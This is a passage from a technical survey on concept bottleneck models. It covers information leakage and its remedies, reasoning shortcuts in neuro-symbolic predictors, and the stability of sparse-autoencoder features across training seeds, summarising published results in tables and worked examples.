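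Adding a spare, unlabelled unit didn't solve the problem. The unit didn't consistently learn the missing concept across runs, and it sometimes carried information about the other two concepts. Concept whitening didn't prevent leakage either, since uncorrelated representations can still depend on each other.

### Hard scores and side channels

An obvious remedy is to pass only 0 or 1 to the label predictor. These are called hard scores, as opposed to soft scores such as 0.90. In the opening example, both species would get a 1, which would remove the extra information. Accuracy can drop drastically if a model was relying on leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports 99.5% accuracy with soft scores and 48.6% with hard scores on an artificial dataset called AmbiguousBlobs.

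Even hard scores can leak information through their errors. In the digit experiment, every "yes" to "is a 4" would be a mistake, but if the encoder made it mostly on 9s, a "yes" would suggest an odd number. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more information about the data than one might expect.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) summarises two additions to hard models that Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2022. One is a side channel, a separate set of units for information that the concepts lack. The other is autoregressive prediction, in which the model predicts concepts one at a time and each prediction can depend on earlier ones. In the earlier example of hooked beaks and strong talons, confirming a hooked beak would raise the probability of strong talons from 0.5 to 0.9. Predicting concepts in sequence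 is slow, and a 2024 method by Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoids it by modelling all the concepts' probabilities jointly.

Side channels raise accuracy, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that they make a model harder to interpret and, like the unlabelled block in a hybrid CBM, less responsive to corrections.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these designs on CUB and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs with 85 attributes. The table gives task accuracy.

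| Model | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, joint training | 70.8% | 87.6% |
| Hard scores, joint training | 65.0% | 85.3% |
| Soft scores, independent training | 63.9% | 85.2% |
| Hard scores, independent training | 64.4% | 83.6% |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% | 88.4% |
| Opaque network | 91.9% | 89.3% |

With joint training, hard scores reduced accuracy by 5.8 points on CUB and 2.3 on AwA2. They made little difference on CUB with independent training, in which the label predictor learns from true concept labels and so cannot learn to use leaked information. The autoregressive model did better than all the simpler bottlenecks, so ignoring how concepts depend on each other may cause much of the accuracy loss from hard scores.

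The accuracy of the soft, jointly trained models dipped partway through a series of corrections, much as in the black-wings example. Hard models improved slowly at first but reached high accuracy once most of the concepts were right.

### Two scores for leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the two inequalities into scores. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

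CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the entropy of the task label. Suppose there are four equally common species, so H(y) is 2 bits, and two of them have black wings. The true label carries 1 bit about the species. If the learned score separates all four, it carries 2 bits, and CTL_i is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

The interconcept leakage score for concepts i and j is

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

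ICL measures whether two learned concept scores share more information with each other than their true labels do. Averaging over concepts gives one CTL and one ICL figure for the whole model.

Accuracy can't replace such measures, as one pair of models shows. Both classified 3D Shapes images with 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy, and they differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. On a measure of how badly a model responds to corrections, where 0 is best, the first scored 0.000 and the second 0.674. The leakage scores correctly indicated that the second model was leakier.

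Parisini and colleagues then trained 60 or 70 models on each of six artificial datasets and correlated leakage with the same measure of intervention performance. They included an older measure, the oracle impurity score (OIS), which measures information about other concepts in each concept's representation.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
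| dSprites, weakly correlated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3D Shapes, weakly correlated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Tabular data, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, strongly correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D Shapes, strongly correlated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL had a higher correlation than OIS on every dataset, although one of its six correlations is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.059). ICL had a higher correlation than OIS on only three of the six datasets, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores consistently outperform OIS. Both scores stay close to zero for hard models, as they should, while OIS doesn't. All this evidence comes from artificial data with a handful of concepts, so it doesn't show how well the scores would work with 112 bird attributes.

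A larger λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Unbounded concept scores leaked more than probabilities, and removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons.

A linear label predictor can also cause leakage when the answer depends on combinations of concepts. Suppose a species has either a red beak or black wings, but never both. No weighted sum of the two true labels can express this rule, so joint training adjusts the concept scores to compensate. On a version of 3D Shapes with such a task, soft scores gave 99.8% accuracy and hard scores 85.4%. When the label predictor suited the task, the accuracies were within about two points of each other. This may partly explain why corrections helped less with a linear label predictor in Koh and colleagues' experiments, because correcting a score overwrites the adjustment along with the error.

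Concept embedding models (CEMs) represent each concept by a vector. Estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions, so a 16-number vector can't be compared fairly with a yes-or-no label. Parisini and colleagues therefore compared CEMs with each other. With stronger concept supervision, each vector became more informative about its own concept and also about the others, even though the concepts were nearly independent in the data, while leakage in the concept probabilities fell. A person who reads only those probabilities would therefore conclude that the model leaked less, even though the label predictor was using vectors that leaked more.

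### Penalising the extra information

The ordinary concept loss makes each latent predict its concept, but doesn't stop it from encoding anything else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty that does. During training, their method adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 to each latent. It then penalises the KL divergence from a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean that depends only on the true label, +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". For a present concept, the penalty is

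½(m − 3)²

where m is the latent's value before the noise. It is zero for every image only if all birds with black wings get the same m.

In the opening example, scores of 0.90 and 0.99 correspond to latents of 2.2 and 4.6 before conversion to probabilities. Their penalties are 0.32 and 1.28, so training pulls both towards 3. The noise also makes the leak less useful, because the two species' latents now overlap and the best guess of the species is right only 88% of the time. For scores of 0.98 and 0.99, that accuracy falls to 64%, so the network can no longer reliably leak the species through tiny differences that barely change the concept loss.

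To measure the leakage that remained, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties out of the concept list. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about those properties the latents removed, beyond what the listed concepts explained. The table shows this estimate and the task accuracy for an ordinary CBM and for a model trained with their strictest penalty. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

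| Dataset | Extra information: CBM | Extra information: strict penalty | Task accuracy: CBM | Task accuracy: strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The most revealing result is on 3D Shapes, where the task was to name an object's shape and the concepts were its colour and size, which are almost unrelated to shape. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The ordinary CBM reached 100%, so its "colour" and "size" latents must have carried information about shape. The strict penalty reduced accuracy to 30.1%, close to what colour and size alone can support, so Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the drop as a fault.

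The penalty did much less on photographs, removing only 0.9 of the 18.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 of the 3.8 on CUB. A milder penalty left CUB accuracy at 78.3% but removed even less. The penalty did make corrections more useful on both datasets, where correcting several concepts sometimes increased an ordinary CBM's error.

Galliamov and colleagues apply a broader penalty. With X for the image, Z for the layer before the concepts, C for the concepts and Y for the label, training maximises

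I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − βI(X; C)

The last term penalises all information about the image in the concept layer, including what is needed to detect the concepts, much as β-VAE penalises all information in its latents. The first two terms have to preserve the useful information.

On CUB, the penalty raised the accuracy of a soft, jointly trained model from 70.8% to 72.7% and that of the autoregressive model from 76.1% to 77.7%. On AwA2, most changes were within about a point in either direction. The soft model's OIS on CUB fell from 4.69 to 2.01, which could reflect a large reduction in leakage. However, hard models scored 3.77 and 4.31 before any penalty, almost as high as the soft model, which supports the objection that OIS doesn't isolate leakage.

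The penalty was meant to reduce the information a CBM holds about the image, but when Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in each layer, the penalised CBMs held more than ordinary ones. They suggest that ordinary CBMs compress too much and discard useful features. That could explain why the penalised models were more accurate, but their lower leakage scores can't be due to holding less image information overall.

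### The case for benign leakage

All these remedies treat leakage as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some of it is necessary because concept lists are usually incomplete. A complete concept set satisfies

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

which means that once the true concepts are known, the image adds nothing about the label. Few real lists come close. Labelling is expensive, nobody can anticipate every property that a future task will need, and automatically generated lists also tend to leave a gap in accuracy below opaque networks. A bottleneck that passes on nothing but its concepts can't close this gap, however well it is trained. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that users won't accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability, and concludes that the missing information has to reach the label predictor somehow.

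The question is then where the extra information goes. Suppose each representation Ĉ_i consists of a part C̄_i that an intervention changes and a residual R_i that it leaves alone, and let R stand for all the residuals together. Leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), means that the residuals contain everything about the label that the image shows and the concepts lack.
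- Localisation, I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_₋ᵢ), means that the changeable part adds as much about the label as the true concept would. The subscript −i stands for all the other concepts.

If the concept list contains "black wings" but not "white eye ring", sufficiency requires the residuals to record the eye ring when it helps to identify the species. Localisation fails if the residuals also record wing colour, because the label predictor could then get it from them and correcting the "black wings" score would add nothing. The leak in the opening example isn't benign because a single number encodes both wing colour and species, so a correction overwrites both.

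To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss under full intervention:

L_int = E[L_y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

In this formula, g is the encoder and f is the label predictor, the reverse of the notation used for CBMs above. For each training image, the method sets every concept to its true value, keeps the encoder's residuals, and measures the ordinary task loss. This requires one more pass through the label predictor, which added about 10% to the training time of a CEM.

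A short proof connects this loss to sufficiency. The lowest average loss a label predictor can reach is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the label that remains given the concepts and residuals. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C), and training can't change H(Y | C), so minimising the loss maximises I(Y; R | C), the information about the label that the residuals add to the concepts. For example, if the true concepts leave four equally likely species, H(Y | C) is 2 bits. Residuals that add 1.5 bits reduce the lowest possible loss to 0.5 bits.

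The proof assumes localisation, which the loss doesn't directly enforce. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. Full intervention always supplies the true wing colour in the same place, so the simplest solution is to read it there and use the residuals for what is missing. As evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an otherwise opaque network with L_int and no concept loss, treating 22 of its ordinary neurons as concept units during interventions. Those neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, and correcting them improved the network's answers.

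The main experiment used a version of CUB with only 7 of the 28 concept groups, which contain 22 concepts. The leaky model was a hybrid CBM with 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled ones, trained with a weight of 5 on L_int. Espinosa Zarlenga compared it with an independently trained CBM, which has almost no leakage.

| Measure | Leaky hybrid | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
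| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

Corrections also helped the leaky model, although they had barely helped earlier hybrids. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the highest weights for each species in the leaky model and in an independent CBM, and found that the two lists shared 4.31 units on average. Two independent CBMs trained from different seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the independent one does.

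### What the residuals can hide

The experiment shows that a model with leakage can still respond to corrections, and that L_int did more than the architecture to make this hybrid use its concepts. The pattern held on four other datasets, but on the hardest, which has 717 kinds of scene with about 20 images each, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the unlabelled units during training to stop them from memorising the images.

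The evidence on interpretability is weaker. Agreement on the five highest weights gives little information about how much of an answer those five units explain. If every unit lies between 0 and 1, five concept units with weights of 2 contribute at most 10 to a species' score, while 500 unlabelled units with weights of 0.1 can contribute up to 50. The concept AUC doesn't cover the unlabelled units. The 25.7-point gap in accuracy suggests that much of the leaky model's success depends on information that its 22 scores don't show.

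Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining which species is in the photograph with explaining the model's answer. An incomplete list can't fully explain the species, but it does explain the non-leaky model's answer, right or wrong, because the model calculates that answer only from the concept scores. Someone who has the 22 scores and the weights can reproduce it. For the leaky model, they would also need the 500 unlabelled numbers. The leaky model is therefore less interpretable in a testable sense, though a partial explanation of a good answer may still be more useful to many users than a full explanation of a bad one.

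Parisini and colleagues give an example in which the difference could matter. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the grade score also encodes an estimate of the spread, correcting the grade changes that estimate too. Benign leakage would prevent this by keeping the estimate in a residual, but the doctor still couldn't see or correct it.

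Distribution shift, where new images differ systematically from the training images, makes this more serious. Suppose an expert corrects all the concepts, and the corrected concepts add 3 to the score for the right species relative to its nearest rival. The residual normally adds another 2, but in photographs from a new camera it might subtract 4. The total is then −1, and the model gives the wrong answer even though every named concept is right. A change of camera can't affect an independent CBM's answer once an expert has supplied all the concepts, because the answer no longer depends on the photograph. However, an independent CBM may be less accurate on familiar images.

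Sufficiency may encourage such residuals, because it requires them to hold all the information about the label that the concepts lack. In the training photographs, that includes any background that happens to correlate with a species. Espinosa Zarlenga, citing earlier work with colleagues, accepts that leakage can severely affect corrections under distribution shift and calls concerns about such spurious cues legitimate. But the paper treats them as general problems of neural networks and doesn't test them. Opaque networks have the same problem, but a bottleneck without a residual limits how such cues can affect the answer, and adding a residual removes that protection.

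The two sides therefore give opposite advice for an incomplete list of concepts. If no more concepts can be labelled, Parisini and colleagues recommend concluding that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga would use a leaky model trained to respond to corrections. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a design between these two, in which their penalty restricts each named latent to its concept and one extra latent holds whatever else the task needs. Researchers could then switch off the extra latent to see how many answers depend on it, and repeat the test on photographs from new places and cameras.

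## Reasoning shortcuts that give right answers from wrong concepts

A reasoning shortcut is a solution that gives correct task labels through concepts with unintended meanings. If nobody labels the concepts during training, a concept score can track the wrong concept altogether, whereas a leaky score contains the right concept and something extra. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driving model that has to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, but whose "red light" unit responds to pedestrians. The model stops whenever it should, but its explanation for stopping is false.

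They study neuro-symbolic predictors, which combine a neural encoder with a rule that a person has written down. The encoder turns an image into concept probabilities, and the rule turns concepts into a label. The training data usually contain only images and labels, in the hope that the rule will force each concept to take on its intended meaning. DeepProbLog, a well-known predictor of this kind, adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to a label:

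p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x), summed over every c with β(c) = y

Here c is a combination of concept values and β is the rule.

Suppose a photograph shows a pedestrian but no red light, and the encoder initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian". If it treats the two as independent, the probability of stopping for either one is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Raising the red-light probability by 0.01 would add 0.008, while raising the pedestrian probability by 0.01 would add only 0.001. Training on the correct label "stop" therefore reinforces the red-light mistake more strongly than it corrects the low pedestrian probability.

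Two other predictors use the rule differently, but neither prevents shortcuts. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the same sum, added as a penalty when training a network that predicts the label directly. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

### Two bits and two digits

Suppose each image shows two handwritten bits and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. An encoder that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which still differ, and (0, 0) into (1, 1), which still match. The label comes out right on every possible example, so no amount of extra data can reveal the error. Like the rotated latents in the independence argument, this encoder fits the data exactly as well as the intended solution.

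Addition is more informative. Suppose the label is the sum of two handwritten digits, and the same network reads each digit separately, reading d as α(d). If the data contain every double, such as 3 + 3 = 6, then α(d) + α(d) = 2d, so α(d) = d for every digit, and the network learns to read digits from the sums alone.

With fewer pairs, a model can misread digits and still get every sum right. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a small example with only two sums, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. A model that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1 gets both right, because 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. Adding 1 + 2 = 3 to the data would rule this model out, since it would compute 0 + 1 = 1. So doubles are enough to rule out wrong readings, but they aren't always necessary.

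*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a guarantee for shared readers trained on limited data. It requires the rule to give a different label to each pair of identical digits. Addition meets this condition, but XOR doesn't, because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. Even for addition, with two digits per image, the guarantee only bounds the reading error by a constant times the square root of the label error, so a label error of 1% still allows a reading error on the order of 10%.

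### Counting the wrong readings

The general account describes an encoder by what it does to the true concepts. Let α be the relabeling that sends each true combination g to the combination the encoder reports. The encoder gets every training label right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data

The intended solution is α(g) = g. Every other relabeling α that satisfies the condition is a shortcut, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the number of relabelings that satisfy it.

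If the data contain every combination of concept values and the encoder can learn any relabeling, the relabelings that keep every answer right can be counted. When M combinations lead to the same label, the encoder can map each of them to any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. For XOR, two combinations lead to each label, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 such relabelings, and 15 of them get the concepts wrong. One of these maps both matching pairs of bits to (0, 0) and both differing pairs to (0, 1), so its first "bit" is always 0.

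The number of relabelings that leave every answer unchanged grows extremely fast. In a simplified driving task with the concepts "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian", the car may go only if the green light is present and the other two are absent. The other seven combinations all mean "stop", so each can be relabeled as any of the seven without changing the answer. That gives 7⁷ = 823,543 relabelings, and only one is correct. Labels alone identify the concepts only if each label comes from a single combination, which is rarely true of a useful rule.

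An encoder can also mix relabelings, for example by dividing its probability between two of them. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a theorem about these mixtures for DeepProbLog and similar methods. If the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label, a task with no shortcuts among the fixed relabelings has none among the mixtures either. Researchers using these methods can therefore concentrate on removing shortcuts among the fixed relabelings.

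There are four main ways to do so:

- Separate processing restricts which relabelings the encoder can learn. A shared reader can do only four things to a bit: keep it, flip it, always report 0 or always report 1. For XOR, this reduces the 15 shortcuts to one, the flip. If the label is the parity of three bits, even the flip fails, because changing three bits changes the parity.
- Reconstruction adds a decoder that has to rebuild the image from the concepts, so two different combinations can't share a code. With three-bit parity and an unrestricted encoder, this cuts the number of relabelings from 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576.
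- Concept labels fix α directly for each combination that someone labels. Labelling three of the four combinations behind each parity value leaves 4 × 4 = 16 relabelings, or only the correct one if reconstruction is also perfect.
- Extra tasks require the same α to satisfy several rules. In the example with 0, 1 and 2, the wrong reader gets both sums right, but it gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the product of 0 and 2.

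The short paper by Marconato and colleagues shows that the number of concept labels an unrestricted encoder needs grows in proportion to the number of bit combinations, which doubles with every added bit and reaches 1,024 at ten bits. Combining remedies can greatly reduce this number. With a shared reader, for instance, labelling a single handwritten 0 is enough to rule out the flip in the XOR task.

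### Results on digits and driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues tested whether complete data prevents shortcuts. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on every combination of three bits (for parity) or two digits (for addition), and kept 30 models per method that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of the parity models and 83% to 100% of the addition models had learned a shortcut, but none did when they processed each bit or digit separately. This remedy needs no additional labels, but someone has to know how to divide the input into parts, which is easy for two digits side by side and much harder for a street scene.

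They then cut the training data to 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones, in a task called MNIST-EvenOdd. With so few pairs, a model can confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the sums right. If it reads 4 as 5 and 8 as 7, for example, the sum is still 12. All the models in the table processed digits separately. The scores are F1 for the concepts, from 0 to 100, and the entropy penalty encourages a model to use all the digits equally often.

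| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With nothing added, the label scores were 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1, although the models misread almost every digit. Reconstruction failed because, if a model consistently reads 4 as 5, its decoder can learn to draw a 4 whenever it receives a 5. Even the best combination did poorly with the semantic loss, perhaps because that method predicts labels through an extra neural layer, which can compensate for wrong concepts.

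Adding a second task was much more effective than any single remedy in the table. On another small set of digit pairs, concept scores were zero for all three methods when they learned only the sum, and between 38 and 78 when they learned only the product. Learning both raised the scores to between 98 and 99.8. This required no digit labels, but every example needed two answers, and most applications don't have a second rule that constrains the same concepts so well.

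The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a set of frames from real drives. Each frame has 21 yes-or-no concepts, and the model has to predict which of four actions are appropriate: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
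| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Encoder trained on concept labels alone, then frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. The last row suggests that this encoder can reach a concept score of only about 60, so the low score of 39.4 reflects shortcuts as well as difficult images. For some actions, DeepProbLog without concept labels predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene. Labels didn't fix this for left turns, because annotators had often marked the relevant concepts as absent when they were present. Part of the labelling budget therefore has to go towards making the labels accurate.

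Shortcuts do the most damage when someone reuses the concepts under a different rule. Suppose an ambulance uses the encoder that reports pedestrians as red lights, and its rule allows it to cross a red light in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on with a pedestrian in the road. Marconato and colleagues describe a similar failure in which networks that learned to read digits from a few sums can't multiply the same digits.

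The theory assumes that the rule is correct and the labels have no noise, so these failures occur even under favourable conditions. As of August 2026, the overview by Marconato and colleagues still describes finding effective remedies that don't require substantial annotation as an open problem.

### When the model also learns the rule

Most concept bottleneck models learn the rule that maps concepts to labels instead of being given it. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of reasoning shortcuts to these models. Some differences between the learned and intended concepts are harmless here. If a model uses 7 as its internal code for 3, and its rule treats that code as 3, a person can match the codes to digits afterwards. A joint reasoning shortcut fits the labels, but its concepts and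 rule don't match the intended ones under any reordering or one-to-one renaming.

One task is to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain pairs of two even digits, pairs of two odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct answers for the three kinds of pair, which are 0, 0 and 1. For an even digit followed by an odd one, which the training data omit, it gives −1 instead of 1. The concepts and the rule are both simpler than the intended ones, so training is more likely to find them.

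Learning the rule makes the ambiguity much worse. With only a handful of digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. Part of the increase comes from codes that the encoder never uses. If it outputs only 0 and 1, the training labels don't restrict what the learned rule would do with a 3 and a 4.

How much reasoning shortcuts matter depends on the task. Ordinary addition has no shortcuts when the model processes digits separately, and a concept bottleneck trained on it without concept labels scored 0.99 out of 1 on the digits and learned the correct rule. When trained to predict the parity of the sum, without the gap in the data, it scored 0.09 on the concepts. DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rule, scored 0.43. On images of simple 3D objects sorted by a logical formula, the two models' concept scores were 0.19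 and 0.25, although both predicted nearly all labels correctly.

They also measured results on the missing kind of pair, an even digit followed by an odd one. "Rule labels" here means training the rule directly on true digits and their correct answers.

| Concept labels | Rule labels | Label score, familiar pairs | Label score, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
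| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 means the model was wrong almost every time, as expected if it used the subtraction shortcut. Perfect concept labels alone raised the score to only 0.40, because they teach the encoder to read digits but don't teach the rule how to handle combinations it has never received. Only full supervision of both parts gave reliable answers, and even then the learned rule scored 0.69 on the missing pairs when given the true digits.

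The easier remedies (reconstruction, the entropy penalty and contrastive learning) did not improve the accuracy of the concepts or the rule beyond what concept labels achieved. Contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image, did stop the encoder from merging different digits into one code, but a model that keeps ten digits apart can still attach the wrong meaning to each of them.

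### Making the model uncertain instead

If labels can't separate two readings, a model's output could at least show that either might be right. In the XOR task with label 1, the data are equally consistent with (0, 1) and (1, 0), so a well-calibrated encoder would give each a probability of 0.5. An encoder that treats the bits as independent can't do this. If it gives each bit a 0.5 probability of being 1, all four combinations get a probability of 0.25, including the two with the wrong label, and the probability of the correct label falls to 0.5. The loss therefore favors putting high probability on one reading, even though the data don't support it over the other.

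BEARS, a 2024 method from Marconato and others, trains several encoders, rewards differences between their concept predictions, and averages their outputs. A later method, NeSyDM, uses a diffusion model to represent how the concepts depend on one another. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, obtain the uncertainty from a single trained model. They list every way of exchanging concept values that leaves the rule's output unchanged, apply each exchange to the model's probabilities, and average the results.

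Their main test uses the digits 0 to 5 with three labels, one for 0, one for 1 and 2, and one for 3, 4 and 5. If a model gives the digits 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, averaging over the six possible orders gives each digit 1/3. The probability of their shared label stays at 1, so label accuracy can't change. The table gives the calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, on the digits 1 to 5.

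| Method | Models trained | Label accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 99.6% | 0.588 |
| Averaging over exchanges | 1 | 99.6% | 0.013 |
| Loss that rewards even probabilities | 1 | 99.5% | 0.054 |
| NeSyDM | 1 | 99.3% | 0.049 |
| NeSyDM, ten times the training | 1 | 99.7% | 0.021 |
| BEARS | 5 | 99.7% | 0.102 |

None of these methods needs concept labels. But the comparison favours averaging, because Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf gave it the exact groups of interchangeable digits, while BEARS and NeSyDM had to learn uncertainty by training on labels. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf acknowledge that averaging is exact only if the exchanges are true symmetries of the data. In real driving scenes, red lights and pedestrians differ in how often they appear and in what else is on the road, so an ensemble or a more flexible model may represent the uncertainty better.

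After averaging has made the model well calibrated, it still can't tell a 3 from a 4 or a 5, and a guess among them is right about a third of the time. But its uncertainty shows where concept labels would be useful. In this task, the model already identifies 0 correctly, so the whole labelling budget could go to the digits from 1 to 5.

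## Whether learned concepts stay the same across seeds and inputs

When the task labels fit several versions of a concept, the random seed can determine which one a network learns, so another training run might have explained the same answer with different concepts. Changing a few pixels in the input may also switch "red beak" off, and a new camera may affect every photograph. A model can be stable across training runs, under small input changes or under a shift in the data without being stable in the other two ways, so each needs a separate test. For example, a "red beak" unit might appear in every run even though red berries can wrongly activate it.

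### Matching features from two runs

The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 7,041 in another. To find matches, researchers compare the latents' dictionary columns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They usually pair the latents one to one, so that several latents in one run can't match the same latent in the other, and choose the pairing with the highest total similarity. They then count a pair as the same feature if its similarity is above a threshold, often 0.7.

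Suppose two SAEs have three latents each, and the best pairing gives similarities of 0.95, 0.72 and 0.40. At a threshold of 0.7, they share two of their three features. Some studies report the average similarity instead, which is 0.69 here. If all three pairs had a similarity of 0.69, the average would be the same but the SAEs would share no features, so the fraction of shared features can't be compared directly with the average similarity.

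In a space of hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. But the threshold is still loose, because it allows an angle of nearly 46 degrees. The mixture u = (r + h)/√2 has a similarity of 0.71 with r, so a latent that responded equally to red beaks and hooked beaks would count as a match for one that responded only to red beaks.

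### Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave each SAE the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed that set its initial weights. They matched the latents of different SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. Two with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

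The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents than those that used TopK. These differences help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used L1 and smaller dictionaries, found that more than 90% of features were shared.

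The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in the other run, at a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might have missed the country-name feature.

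In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature in one run reappeared in the other 95. They found that 52% of features were stable, defined as reappearing in at least 95% of those runs, and 10% were unstable, defined as reappearing in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, much more often than Paulo and Belrose found using larger dictionaries, other language models and a stricter test that included the encoder.

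Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction before passing it back to GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, to make up for the unstable ones being less active. Even so, removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features, compared with 11.3% of stable ones. Stable features more often concerned phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings.

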